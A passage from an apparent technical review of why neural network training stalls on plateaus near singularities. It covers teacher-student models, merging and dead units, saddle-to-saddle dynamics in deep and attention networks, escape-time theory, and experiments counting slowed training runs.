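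$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{4}{\pi}\,\frac{\sin^2\kappa}{(3-\cos\kappa)^{1/2}(5+\cos\kappa)^{3/2}}$$

for teacher vectors of length 1. At a right angle this agrees with Saad and Solla's $\tau$ for two units. The growth rate falls as $\kappa^2$ when $\kappa$ is small. The loss at the saddle falls even faster, as $\kappa^4$, because a single doubled unit imitates two similar teacher units well.

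| Angle between teacher units | Time constant $\tau$ | Loss on the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 15 | 0.012 |
| 30° | 65 | 0.0005 |
| 10° | 540 | 0.000007 |

Inoue and colleagues measured plateaus in the solved equations and found that their length grew roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$, which is steeper than the $\kappa^{-2}$ that the escape rate alone implies. They counted training as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of the loss fell more slowly than a fixed threshold. This definition may explain part of the gap, since at small angles the loss also falls slowly after the escape. Simulations with 1,000 inputs and random starting weights gave curves like those from the equations.

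Saad and Solla found that when the teacher's units differ in strength, the student specialises to them one at a time, in order of importance. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) gives the timing for a wide teacher with orthogonal units whose strengths fall off as a power law. The student recovers the $p$-th strongest unit at a time proportional to $p^\beta$, where the exponent $\beta$ describes how quickly the strengths fall. Each unit has its own plateau and drop in loss. With many units, the drops overlap and the total loss can fall smoothly, so a smooth training curve does not show that individual units learn without delay.

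### Small inputs and uneven inputs

Saad and Solla assume uncorrelated inputs with variance 1. Yoshida and Okada extended their equations to inputs with any covariance matrix and showed that only the matrix's eigenvalues matter. Each eigenvalue is the variance of the inputs along one of the matrix's principal directions. Using two student units and two teacher units, Yoshida and Okada compared plateaus for different eigenvalues.

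When the eigenvalues of the input covariance matrix were all equal, reducing them made the plateau longer and lower. Its length grew faster than in inverse proportion to the eigenvalue. In a linear network, by contrast, halving the input variance exactly halves the speed of learning.

The nonlinearity explains the difference. For small signals, $\varphi(s)$ is nearly a straight line, and two linear units with different weights can always be replaced by one doubled unit. Only the curved part of $\varphi$ rewards specialisation, and for small signals it is proportional to $s^3$. Repeating Inoue and colleagues' calculation for perpendicular teacher units and inputs of variance $\mu$ gives the escape rate

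$$\frac1\tau = \frac{4}{\pi}\,\frac{\mu^3}{(2+\mu)^{1/2}(2+3\mu)^{3/2}}.$$

For small $\mu$, the escape rate and the plateau's loss both scale as $\mu^3$, while the student learns the linear part of the target at a rate proportional to $\mu$.

The average eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris and 0.112 for MNIST. If all eigenvalues equalled these averages, the Iris plateau would have a loss of about 0.16 and a time constant of 0.3, and the MNIST plateau would have a loss of about 0.00008 and a time constant of 2,900. An MNIST run of ordinary length could then end while the student was still on the plateau, which fits Yoshida and Okada's suspicion that plateaus can go unnoticed.

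However, the eigenvalues of real data are far from equal. To isolate the effect of their spread, Yoshida and Okada set half of the eigenvalues to $1 + \Delta/2$ and the other half to $1 - \Delta/2$, which kept the average at 1. The plateau became shorter as $\Delta$ grew. A likely reason is that the escape rate rises more than proportionally with the variance, so the high-variance directions gain more speed than the low-variance ones lose.

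This result helps explain why plateaus are prominent in theory papers. Those papers usually assume independent inputs of equal variance because this simplifies the mathematics. For a given average variance, a spread of variances shortens the plateau, and these inputs have no spread. In real data, the input covariance usually has a few large eigenvalues and many small ones. The theory gives only a rough guide for Iris, though, because it assumes many inputs and Iris has four.

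### Several outputs and a limited dataset

With several outputs, overlapping units generally receive different gradients, so their separation does not have to grow from a small initial difference. Yoshida and Okada cite their earlier analysis with Ryo Karakida and Amari, in which they found that additional outputs weaken the plateau.

They also point out that the number of outputs does not determine whether a plateau occurs. Their Iris network had clear plateaus despite its three outputs, but it used ReLU hidden units, and the arguments about smooth units don't apply to those.

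All these calculations give the student a new example at every step, whereas Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik (1998), in *Statistical Physics and Practical Training of Soft-Committee Machines*, considered a fixed training set. In very wide networks, they found an abrupt transition at a critical number of examples, below which the typical trained student remains unspecialised. Their simulations of stochastic gradient descent reached plateaus that matched the calculated unspecialised states. A student with too little data may therefore stay unspecialised because the data don't favour specialisation, in which case longer training would not help.

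### When the best solution is near a singularity

As the angle between two teacher units shrinks, the optimum moves towards the overlap singularity. Park, Inoue and Okada (2005) reported in *Slow Dynamics due to Singularities of Hierarchical Learning Machines* that a second slow stretch, which they called a quasi-plateau, then appears in addition to the familiar plateau. Both slowdowns became extremely severe when the optimum was close to a singularity.

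A simple model shows why training can slow down twice. Let $q$ be the separation between two student units and $q^*$ the separation at the optimum. To leading order, the flow has the form

$$\dot q = c\,q\,(q^{*2} - q^2),$$

with a positive constant $c$. The separation leaves zero at the rate $cq^{*2}$ and approaches $q^*$ at the rate $2cq^{*2}$. Both rates fall fourfold when $q^*$ halves, so the student is slow to leave the singularity and almost as slow to reach the optimum.

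In the redundant case, $q^*$ is zero and the flow is $\dot q = -cq^3$, which gives the same power-law convergence as for a merging pair whose target a single unit can represent.

Richert and colleagues studied a student with four units learning from a teacher with two. Each teacher unit acquired two student copies, and the loss fell as $t^{-2}$. When they linearised the equations at the solution, two of the four eigenvalues in their reduced description were zero. The slow variables shrank as $t^{-1/2}$, as the cubic flow predicts.

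Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026), in *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, counted the flat directions at the solution for networks whose hidden units square their input. When a student with $K$ hidden units learns from a teacher with $M < K$, and both take $d$ inputs, there are $(d-M)(K-M)$ flat directions beyond those that come from the model's rotational symmetry. Six student units, three teacher units and 1,000 inputs give 2,991. Along these directions the spare units add something the teacher lacks, but the output changes only with the square of the movement, so the loss rises only with the fourth power of the movement.

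### One extra neuron

Xu and Du (2023) proved a simple case of this slowdown in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*. The teacher is a single ReLU unit, the student is a sum of $n$ ReLU units, and the inputs are standard normal. The loss falls exponentially with training time $t$ when $n = 1$, but only as $t^{-3}$ when $n \geq 2$.

Their simplest example has two student units placed symmetrically on either side of $v$, each at an angle $\theta$ to it. The component of each unit along $v$ quickly reaches half of $v$, so the two weight vectors add up to the right answer. From then on only the angle has to shrink. For a target vector of length 1, Xu and Du's gradient formula gives

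$$\dot\theta \approx -\frac{\theta^2}{\pi}, \qquad L \approx \frac{\theta^3}{6\pi},$$

so $\theta$ approaches $\pi/t$ and the loss approaches $\pi^2/(6t^3)$. The loss is about $1.6\times10^{-6}$ at $t = 100$ and takes until $t = 1{,}000$ to fall by another factor of 1,000. Near the solution, the loss of a single student unit falls as $e^{-t}$ and covers the same factor in about 7 units of time.

The loss is cubic in $\theta$ because the ReLU has a kink. Once the two weight vectors add up to $v$, the student's output is wrong only for inputs on which one unit is active and the other is not. The fraction of such inputs is proportional to $\theta$, and the error on them is also of order $\theta$, so the average squared error is of order $\theta\times\theta^2=\theta^3$. With smooth units, merging leaves an error of order $q^2$ on nearly every input, so the loss is of order $q^4$.

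In general, if the loss near the singularity rises as $q^p$ with $p > 2$, gradient flow obeys $\dot q \propto -q^{p-1}$, and

$$q \propto t^{-1/(p-2)}, \qquad L \propto t^{-p/(p-2)}.$$

Setting $p = 4$ gives the $t^{-2}$ rate for smooth units and redundant mixture components, and $p = 3$ gives Xu and Du's $t^{-3}$ rate. At an ordinary minimum, $p = 2$ and convergence is exponential.

Gradient descent avoids the slowdown and converges exponentially if all student units start parallel to $v$ or all start identical, but a random start has zero probability of satisfying either condition exactly. For other starts, Xu and Du track the sum of the distances between the units' components perpendicular to $v$. They prove that this sum cannot shrink faster than $1/t$, which gives the lower bound on the loss.

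The proof requires starting weights with a standard deviation proportional to $n^{-4226}$, but the paper's simulations showed the same exponent with a standard deviation of 0.1. Before the slowdown begins, the units turn towards $v$ and their sum converges exponentially, so the loss is already low. The slowdown is a long tail on the training curve rather than a plateau at a poor solution, though it would matter to someone who needs a very accurate fit.

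Spare units can also lower the final loss. When Richert and colleagues added noise to the teacher's outputs and kept the learning rate fixed, the final loss fell roughly as $1/K$ as the student got wider.

### When greater width speeds training

The redundant-case results concern the end of training. During the early plateau, extra width might help in two ways. A wider student is more likely to have a unit that starts close to a teacher unit, and it may have more descent directions at a saddle.

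In the quadratic networks of Bocchi and colleagues, adding student units shortens the plateau slightly. They found numerically that the best learning rate grows in proportion to the student's width. With the learning rate scaled this way, the loss leaves its plateau as $e^{16t/M}$, at a rate that depends only on the teacher, and the student's width appears in a factor multiplying the exponential. For three teacher units and starting overlaps of around 0.01, their formula implies that even an infinitely wide student would halve its loss only 6 or 7% sooner than a student with three units.

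The adjustment to the learning rate is essential because the output in this model, as in that of Richert and colleagues, is an average over the student's units, so each unit's gradient shrinks as the student gets wider. Richert and colleagues found that the plateau grows in proportion to $K$ at a fixed learning rate, but that networks of different widths have plateaus of the same length when the learning rate increases with $K$. Comparing narrow and wide networks at a single learning rate can therefore make width look harmful when only the effective step size differs.

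Extra width in the student may also help by changing the shape of the loss surface. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) summarises work by Berfin Şimşek and colleagues that counted the regions of critical points created by unit-swapping symmetry. As the student becomes wider, regions of perfect solutions multiply faster than regions of saddles, and outnumber them once the student has about 1.5 times as many units as the teacher. The count doesn't measure how large the regions are or how often training visits them, so we can't use it to predict how long a plateau lasts.

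Wide networks can also have a different kind of plateau. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) let the width $k$ of both student and teacher grow in proportion to the number of inputs. The number of overlaps then grows without limit, so they followed their distribution instead of each one. They expanded the activation function in Hermite polynomials, splitting it into linear, quadratic and higher-degree parts. The student first learns the teacher's linear part and then its quadratic part, if the activation function has one. The loss then stays flat until individual units specialise.

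For activation functions with a quadratic part, the student on this plateau already has the right sum of weight vectors and the right matrix $\sum_i a_ia_i^{\mathsf T}$. Any rotation that mixes the teacher's units preserves that matrix, so the student units don't have to coincide, and each is typically a mixture of all the teacher's units, with an overlap of order $1/\sqrt k$ with each. This plateau comes from a rotation symmetry among units, which is only approximate because the higher-degree parts of the activation function break it.

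The higher-degree parts also determine how long the plateau lasts. Let $r$ be the lowest degree above two that appears in the activation function, which is 3 for tanh and 4 for the ReLU. At a fixed learning rate, the number of examples before specialisation grows as

$$\frac{k^{1+r/2}}{(\log k)^{(r-2)/2}}.$$

Ignoring the logarithm, doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the wait before specialisation by 5.7 for $r = 3$ and by 8 for $r = 4$, while the number of weights only quadruples. In simulations with up to 560 units and 560 inputs, specialisation began at the time given by this formula for values of $r$ from 3 to 6.

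Larger networks did not need smaller learning rates in simulations by Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, who had expected noise from individual examples to force smaller rates and lengthen the plateau to order $k^r$. They attribute the difference to what they call quadratic shielding, in which a student that has learned the linear and quadratic parts has less noise in its gradients. Because the student and teacher grow together in their result, it shows that bigger problems have longer plateaus, but not that adding units to a student lengthens the plateau when the teacher stays the same.

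## Do deep networks pass from one singularity to another?

Deep linear networks that start with small weights pass from one singularity to another, and their loss falls in steps, with a plateau at each singularity. Many two-layer nonlinear networks do the same in simulations. For deep nonlinear networks, the theory of how long plateaus last covers only the first one. The steps become less distinct when the starting weights are larger.

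### One weight per layer

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but because its weights multiply each other, its loss has saddles where training can stall. In 2014, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli solved its training equations exactly for uncorrelated inputs and starting weights aligned with the data. Under those conditions, the network separates into independent chains with one weight per layer.

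Consider one chain with $L$ layers, an input $x$ of variance 1 and a target $sx$, where $s$ is the target's strength. The loss is $\tfrac12(s - a_1a_2\cdots a_L)^2$, so the gradient in each weight contains the product of all the other weights. If every weight starts at the same positive value $a$, they stay equal, and

$$\dot a = a^{L-1}(s - a^L) \approx s\,a^{L-1} \quad \text{for small } a.$$

Only the product of the weights affects the output, so the chain's Fisher matrix has rank at most one. The matrix is zero wherever two or more weights are zero, and the loss gradient vanishes there whatever the target is. At depth 2 the origin is an ordinary saddle, which trajectories leave exponentially. At depth 3 or more, all second derivatives also vanish at the origin, and trajectories leave it following a power law. This escape is the time reversal of the flow that makes redundant units converge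 slowly.

Integrating the approximate equation from a starting weight $a_0$ up to $a = 1$, with $s = 1$, gives a time of $\ln(1/a_0)$ at depth 2 and

$$\frac{a_0^{-(L-2)} - 1}{L-2}$$

at greater depths.

| Depth | Time from $a_0 = 0.5$ | Time from $a_0 = 0.1$ | Time from $a_0 = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 9 | 19 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 49.5 | 199.5 |

The approximation ignores the slowing as the output nears its target, but that hardly matters. Under the full equation, a chain that starts at 0.1 reaches half of its target after 2.3, 9.1 and 49.7 units of time at the three depths. The loss barely changes during almost all of this time. At depth 4, the output is only 0.01 after 45 units of time, and the loss has fallen by 2%.

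Much of the slowdown from depth comes from a smaller starting output. Weights of 0.1 give an output of 0.01 at depth 2 but 0.0001 at depth 4. If all three chains start with an output of 0.01 instead, the times are 2.3, 3.6 and 4.5.

### A staircase of saddles

A network with several inputs and outputs has one chain for each singular value of the matrix of correlations between inputs and targets, and that singular value is the chain's strength $s$. Suppose a depth-2 network has strengths 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and every weight in its chains starts at 0.001. The chains reach half of their targets at times 6.9, 13.1 and 24.9. Each chain takes about $2.2/s$ units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its target, so the loss has flat stretches between its drops. Smaller starting weights move the drops further apart but don't change how long each one takes.

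After the first drop, the network has learned the strongest chain and the others are still near zero, so its output is nearly the best that a network with a single hidden unit could produce. The gradient is nearly zero too, because the unlearned chains have tiny weights and the learned chain has almost no error left to correct. The network is close to a saddle, and it stays there until the next chain grows. In this pattern, which researchers call saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training passes through a series of near-stationary points, each equivalent to a larger network than the last.

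In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) looked for the same process outside linear networks. Their framework covers any layer that adds up the contributions of interchangeable units. These units are hidden neurons in fully connected layers, kernels in convolutional layers, and attention heads in self-attention layers. Kernels are small filters that the network slides across an image, and attention heads combine information from different positions in a sequence. A function counts as simple if few units can express it.

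Every stationary point of a narrow network reappears in any wider network of the same type, at any depth. This theorem extends Fukumizu and Amari's result to more kinds of layer and more ways of adding a redundant unit. In any network, a unit can be copied and its output weight split between the two copies, and the different splits form the critical line. If the activation function is zero at zero, a unit whose weights are all zero can also be added. ReLU networks also allow a new unit whose input weights are a positive multiple of an existing unit's, and linear networks allow one whose input weights are any linear combination of those of existing units.

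In the simulations, the saddles that training visited came from these additional constructions, not from the general copy-and-split rule. The critical line therefore seems to be a poor predictor of where training goes from small weights, even though it exists in all these networks. The theorem also does not establish whether a reappearing point is a saddle or a local minimum.

### Sets that training cannot leave

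A saddle explains why training stalls for a while. To explain why the network is only slightly more complex at the next stall, Zhang and colleagues use invariant manifolds, which are smooth sets that gradient flow stays on if it starts there. Two examples from the work on stochastic collapse are the set where two units are identical and the set where all of a tanh unit's weights are zero. On either set, the network behaves like one with fewer units.

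Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, studied the sets that are invariant for every dataset and every loss function. They call these sets structural because they depend only on the network's architecture. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the output's gradients at the training inputs. A closed smooth set is therefore invariant if, at each of its points, the output's gradient for every possible input is tangent to the set.

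Their simplest example is a network with two exponential units, $v_1e^{a_1x} + v_2e^{a_2x}$. The set where $v_1 = v_2$ and $a_1 = a_2$ is a structural invariant manifold. The only others are the rest of the parameter space and the entire parameter space. A trajectory that starts with unequal units can therefore approach this set but cannot reach it in finite time.

Most of the overlap singularity is not invariant in this sense. Zhao and colleagues proved that equal, nonzero input weights stay equal for all data only if the output weights are also equal. In the notation for a merging pair, the only invariant case is $u = 0$ and $z = 0$. The other points on the critical line are stationary for one dataset but would not be for another.

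Structural invariant manifolds come from symmetries. Swapping two units never changes the output, and it leaves the weights unchanged only when the two units are identical. With an odd activation function such as tanh, flipping the signs of a unit's input and output weights together also preserves the output, which gives further invariant manifolds. Zhao and colleagues proved that no others exist for two-layer networks with one output and a generic smooth activation function. Combining swaps produces a hierarchy of these manifolds. For example, a network with 10 inputs and 100 hidden units has 1,100 weights, but if its units fall into three groups of identical copies, training moves it in only 33 dimensions and it can compute only what three units can.

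Training from random weights never starts exactly on such a set, so what matters is how long a nearby trajectory stays nearby. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the weights of two nearly identical units. When $\delta$ is zero its rate of change is zero, so for a smooth loss the rate is at most $K|\delta|$, where $K$ is a bound on the loss's curvature. It follows that

$$|\delta(t)| \le |\delta(0)|\,e^{Kt},$$

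and growing from $\delta_0$ to a distance $D$ takes at least $\ln(D/\delta_0)/K$. With $K = 1$, growth from 0.001 to 0.1 takes at least 4.6 units of time, and every tenfold reduction in the starting difference adds at least 2.3. All that time the two units do roughly the work of one.

This is a lower bound, and the wait can be much longer. The origin of the chain is also an invariant set. At depth 2 the chain's weights grow at a constant relative rate, so the delay is logarithmic in the starting distance. At greater depths the relative growth rate is $s\,a^{L-2}$, which shrinks near the origin and so produces the power law.

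### What grows first

A network can move between saddles along invariant manifolds. A suitable small push from a saddle equivalent to $h$ units puts the network on a manifold where it acts like $h + 1$ units, and gradient flow then takes it to a stationary point of that effective size. Zhang and colleagues used partly heuristic arguments to study whether training provides such a push in two-layer networks, and found two different mechanisms by which it can.

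In the first, each unit's output is linear in its input weights, as in a linear network. While the weights are small, every unit grows along every singular direction of the data, at a rate set by that direction's strength, so the strongest direction comes to dominate in all units at once. If the weights start at size $\epsilon$ and the two largest strengths are $s_1$ and $s_2$, then by the time the strongest direction reaches order 1, the second strongest has reached about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ this is 0.03 if $s_2$ is half of $s_1$, but 0.5 if $s_2$ is 90% of $s_1$. Data with nearly equal strengths therefore produce hardly any staircase.

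The other mechanism operates when a unit's output is quadratic in its input weights, as in linear self-attention, a simplified attention layer without the usual softmax. Here small initial differences between units grow. In the simplest case a unit's weight obeys $\dot v = v^2$, which is the depth-3 chain equation near zero. If one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.083 when the first reaches 1, so a 10% gap has become a twelvefold one. Under the exponential growth of the linear case, the gap would have stayed at 10%.

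The two mechanisms predict different responses to changes in the network and the data, and simulations agreed with the predictions.

| | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the stages | Unequal strengths in the data | Unequal starting weights |
| Weights during a stage | Low rank, spread over all units | Large in a few heads, near zero in the rest |
| Adding units | Little effect on plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
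| Making all strengths equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Shorter plateaus, but they remain |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together.

Zhang and colleagues also trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart. In both networks the loss clearly dropped twice, each time as one more singular value grew in the first layer. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to distinguish. In the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau is 3.90 for 0 and 1 but 1.38 for 3 and 5. Yoshida and Okada saw no plateaus on MNIST, but Zhang and colleagues started their networks from weights with a standard deviation of one millionth, which favours plateaus.

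Tanh networks, the standard example in work on merging units, are an exception. For small weights tanh is nearly linear, so the units' weight vectors first align along one direction, as in a linear network, but with different lengths. Once the weights are large enough for tanh to be clearly nonlinear, the aligned units are no longer redundant, because $\tanh(2x)$ is not a multiple of $\tanh(x)$, and nothing drives the network towards a one-unit saddle. Zhang and colleagues expect that tanh networks do not generally move from saddle to saddle. This doesn't rule out particular plateaus, such as the symmetric phase that Saad and Solla computed for a similar activation function.

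Mathematicians have proved saddle-to-saddle behaviour for a complete training run only in diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights, and only as the starting weights shrink to zero. In other networks, the first saddle is much better understood than the later ones.

### How long a nonlinear network waits

The chain calculation assumes linear layers that all start equally small. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, removed both assumptions for the first escape. They let the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\epsilon$ and the remaining layers at a scale of order 1. The escape time is then of order

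$$\frac1\Gamma \;\;(r=1), \qquad \frac{\log(1/\epsilon)}{\Gamma} \;\;(r = 2), \qquad \frac{1}{\Gamma\,\epsilon^{\,r-2}} \;\;(r\ge3),$$

where $\Gamma = \|\mathbb{E}[yx]\|$ measures the linear correlation between targets and inputs.

This law is the same as the chain's, except that the number of small layers replaces the depth. The total depth and the width change only the constant factor. For example, a ten-layer chain with every weight at 0.1 needs about 12.5 million units of time to escape. If only two of its weights are 0.1 and the other eight are held at 1, it needs about 2.3 units.

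The proof depends on balance between layers. In linear and ReLU networks, gradient flow conserves the difference between the sums of squared weights in adjacent layers, so layers that start with similar norms grow together. Smooth activation functions break this rule. Rawal and DeWeese showed that the violation depends on $\varphi(s) - s\varphi'(s)$, which for tanh is about $\tfrac23s^3$ when the signal $s$ is small. Close to the saddle the violation is negligible, and the whole network behaves like a single growing chain.

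The activation function must be smooth near zero and pass through the origin with a positive slope. Tanh meets these conditions, as do GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU that are common in current networks, but the ReLU does not. The theorem also assumes a fully connected network with one output, gradient flow on the squared loss, and inputs with mean zero and controlled tails.

Two further conditions are more restrictive. $\Gamma$ must be positive, so the target must have some linear correlation with the inputs. A target such as $\cos x$ with symmetric inputs has none, and any escape then happens on a different timescale. The starting network must also be slightly correlated with the target in the right direction. Reversing the signs of the output weights reverses this correlation, so at most half of ordinary random starts meet the condition. A single chain with weights of equal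 size but the wrong overall sign shrinks to zero and never escapes. Wider networks can grow in other directions, but the theorem gives no escape time for starts that fail the condition.

Rawal and DeWeese varied $r$ from 1 to 6. For each $r$ they measured the escape time at the smallest $\epsilon$, used it to fix one constant, and predicted the times at the other scales. The predictions were close. For $r = 4$ the chain formula makes the escape time proportional to $\epsilon^{-2} - \vartheta^{-2}$, where $\vartheta$ is the size at which they count the network as having escaped. As $\epsilon$ rose from 12% to 60% of $\vartheta$, the ratio of measured time to this formula changed by less than 10% for each of tanh, GELU and SiLU. The calculation that gave 49.5 starts at 10% of its endpoint, close to the range where the formula fits best. Because the constant is fitted for each $r$, the tests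 support the predicted dependence of escape time on $\epsilon$ but provide little evidence about absolute times.

Experiments also supported the predicted dependence on $\Gamma$. Teacher units contribute to $\Gamma$ as vectors, so their contributions can cancel. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, two equally strong teacher units at an angle of 150° give a $\Gamma$ 2.7 times smaller than two at a right angle, so escape should take 2.7 times as long. Across 18 combinations of inputs and teachers, $\Gamma$ predicted held-out escape times with an average error of about 1%, compared with 49% for a rule that added the strengths. Escape time also scaled as $1/\Gamma$ with MNIST and CIFAR-10 images as inputs, including for targets made from the class labels. The predictions, derived for gradient flow, also held for ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

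A network with one output escapes the first saddle only once, however many units the teacher has, because $\mathbb{E}[yx]$ is a single vector and the student learns the linear parts of all teacher units together. Linear networks with one output likewise need only one hidden unit and have no intermediate saddles. Further escapes occur only if the network has several outputs or the target has a nonlinear part that the network learns later. Saad and Solla's symmetric phase is the delay before the network learns such a nonlinear part. Rawal and DeWeese's theory does not cover this second delay, because by then the layers no longer have the sizes that the derivation assumes.

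In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) analysed the directions in which gradient descent leaves the origin. Along the best one, the largest singular value of the $\ell$-th weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other, a factor of 2 at the sixteenth layer. The deeper layers are therefore biased towards rank one as the network escapes, as expected for the first step of a staircase. They suggest that the later steps follow the same pattern but have not proved it.

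### Large weights and wide networks

All of these results require training to start close to an invariant set, which almost never happens with large, independent random weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the plateaus shortened as they increased the scale of the starting weights. At intermediate scales, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but the steps were less distinct. In the chain, depth 4 takes more than 20 times as long as depth 2 from a starting weight of 0.1, but only about twice as long from 0.5.

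A layer is "small" here if it shrinks its signal, and small individual weights do not necessarily make it so. In a layer with 1,000 units, standard initialisation schemes draw weights of around 0.03, but the layer passes the signal on at roughly its original size, so it does not count towards $r$. Rawal and DeWeese made their small layers by multiplying the weights of ordinary ones by $\epsilon$. Most practitioners do not do this, and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, give the signal a way around any small layer.

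Plateaus can also form when training starts far from the saddle at the origin. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, which is close to an invariant manifold but far from any saddle. The loss fell exponentially at first and then formed plateaus. When the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout.

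Very wide networks can avoid the staircase in another way. With a common scaling of the weights, a change in the output is the sum of many small contributions, so each weight in a layer of $N$ units needs to move by only about $1/\sqrt N$ of its size, or about 1% for 10,000 units. Because the output changes quickly while the weights hardly move, the network behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. Zhao and colleagues proved that the only invariant manifold of a linear model with independent features is the whole parameter space, so there is no smaller invariant manifold for a trajectory to stay close to.

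In this regime, called the kernel or lazy regime, the loss falls quickly at first and then more slowly, without plateaus. The network still learns some patterns before others, because it learns each at its own exponential rate. A network that learns simple patterns first therefore hasn't necessarily passed through saddles. A smooth exponential loss curve doesn't prove that a network is in the lazy regime either, since the low-rank linear networks produced one while their weights changed substantially.

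## How often do singularities slow training in practice?

In simulations of small networks from random starts, about a quarter to a third of runs slowed down or got stuck near a singularity. Deep networks that train badly also tend to lie closer to singularities, but other faults slow them too, and experiments have only partly separated the causes. For transformers, the networks behind current language models, the best evidence comes from a small model in which plateaus matched near-stationary points of the loss.

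### Counting runs

Guo and colleagues made the largest count, using radial basis function networks. In their main experiment, the teacher and the student each had one input and two Gaussian hidden units of width 0.5. They solved the equations for the average gradient flow instead of training on samples, so there was no sampling noise.

They drew every parameter at random between −2 and 2. The teacher's output weights could be both positive, both negative or opposite in sign, and so could the student's, which gives nine combinations. For each combination they drew 500 teachers and started 20 students per teacher, for a total of 90,000 runs.

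The runs were classified by tracking the Fisher matrix during training and selecting those where the ratio of its smallest to its largest eigenvalue came close to zero. A run counted as affected by elimination if an output weight was nearly zero at some point along the way, and as affected by overlap if the two centres nearly coincided at the end. Runs that finished with an output weight near zero, and so with a dead unit, formed a separate class. The procedure sets no numerical threshold for "nearly".

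They then repeated this with ten units and two inputs, using 50 teachers and 20 starts per teacher, and with a 90-unit network on image data, using 200 starts.

| Outcome | Two units | Ten units | 90 units, image data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast convergence | 61,299 (68.1%) | 675 (67.5%) | 153 (76.5%) |
| Overlap | 6,786 (7.5%) | 109 (10.9%) | 3 (1.5%) |
| Elimination | 11,288 (12.5%) | 56 (5.6%) | 42 (21%) |
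| Dead unit at the end | 10,627 (11.8%) | 123 (12.3%) | 2 (1%) |
| Elimination and overlap | – | 16 (1.6%) | – |
| Elimination and dead unit | – | 21 (2.1%) | – |

The table counts runs but does not show how much longer the affected ones took. The percentages also depend on the ranges from which Guo and colleagues drew the parameters. In the ten-unit experiment, they kept the teacher's units at least 0.5 apart, which excluded targets with nearly overlapping units, where training is slowest.

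Training runs reach the elimination singularity much more often than they are slowed by it. The student can reproduce the teacher only if its output weights have the same signs as the teacher's, and 30,000 of the 90,000 two-unit runs started with matching signs. At least 31,299 of the fast runs therefore moved an output weight through zero, where the Fisher matrix is exactly singular, without a noticeable delay.

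The split between overlap and elimination is less reliable. A pair of units that nearly overlaps and then separates does so when one output weight changes sign, so these criteria count its plateau as elimination. They count a pair as overlap only if it stays together. Guo and colleagues conclude that elimination matters more in both small and large networks, but in their ten-unit runs overlap occurred 125 times, while elimination caused 93 plateaus.

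### Units that die

A Gaussian bump has almost no effect far from its centre. If a student's bump starts far from the teacher's, shrinking its output weight reduces the error faster than moving it does.

Guo and colleagues illustrate this with a student in which only one unit can change. The target bump is centred at −1.95 and the student's at 0.95. During training the student's output weight falls from 1.55 to nearly zero, while its centre drifts away to 1.62. They describe the result as a local optimum, but it is better understood as a plateau that outlasts the run. Let $c$ be the student's centre and $c^*$ the target's. If the output weight always takes its best value for the current centre, their formulas give the loss

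$$L = L_0\left(1 - e^{-2(c-c^*)^2/1.125}\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss with the unit switched off. This falls steadily as $c$ approaches $c^*$, so there is no minimum far away. At a distance of 3.57, however, the slope is only about $10^{-10}$. With a learning rate of 1, moving the centre by 0.1 would take about a billion units of time, and the simulation covered 800.

Dead units were rare on the image data. Guo and colleagues suggest that many different networks fit a real function almost equally well, so a student seldom has to move a unit far to reach one particular place.

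### What the image data can show

The image data came from ECSSD, a benchmark for finding the most prominent object in a picture. Each example described part of an image with seven features, and the target was 1 if that part was prominent and 0 if not. The network had 90 hidden units and 720 parameters to fit 200 examples.

Guo and colleagues could not compute the Fisher matrix here because they did not know the distribution of the inputs, so they relied on the error curves and the weights. In their example of elimination, the training error stops falling while the 64th output weight passes through zero.

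An output weight near zero during a plateau is weak evidence that it caused the plateau. The output weights start at random between −2 and 2, so on average about two of the 90 start within 0.05 of zero, and others cross zero later. In a network this wide, some output weight is likely to be close to zero during any plateau, whatever its cause. The two-unit experiment is more informative because Guo and colleagues could compare the plateau directly with the Fisher matrix.

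### How far an overlap reaches

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2018) observed in *Influence Area of Overlap Singularity in Multilayer Perceptrons* that an overlap can affect training even where the two units are not exactly equal, although in theory it should hold a trajectory only where they are. They attribute this to the error surface, which is much flatter near the overlap than elsewhere, and tested the explanation in one artificial experiment and two on real data.

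In one of the ten-unit radial basis function runs, two units stopped 0.14 apart, over a quarter of a bump's width, with almost no gradient left to separate or merge them. Their output weights, −2.46 and 3.50, had opposite signs, so the pair may have been in one of the nearly flat channels where two units' input weights converge while their output weights grow apart. The final weights alone are not enough to distinguish such a channel from an overlap, so the overlap counts may include pairs that had stalled without merging.

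### Deep networks with and without skip connections

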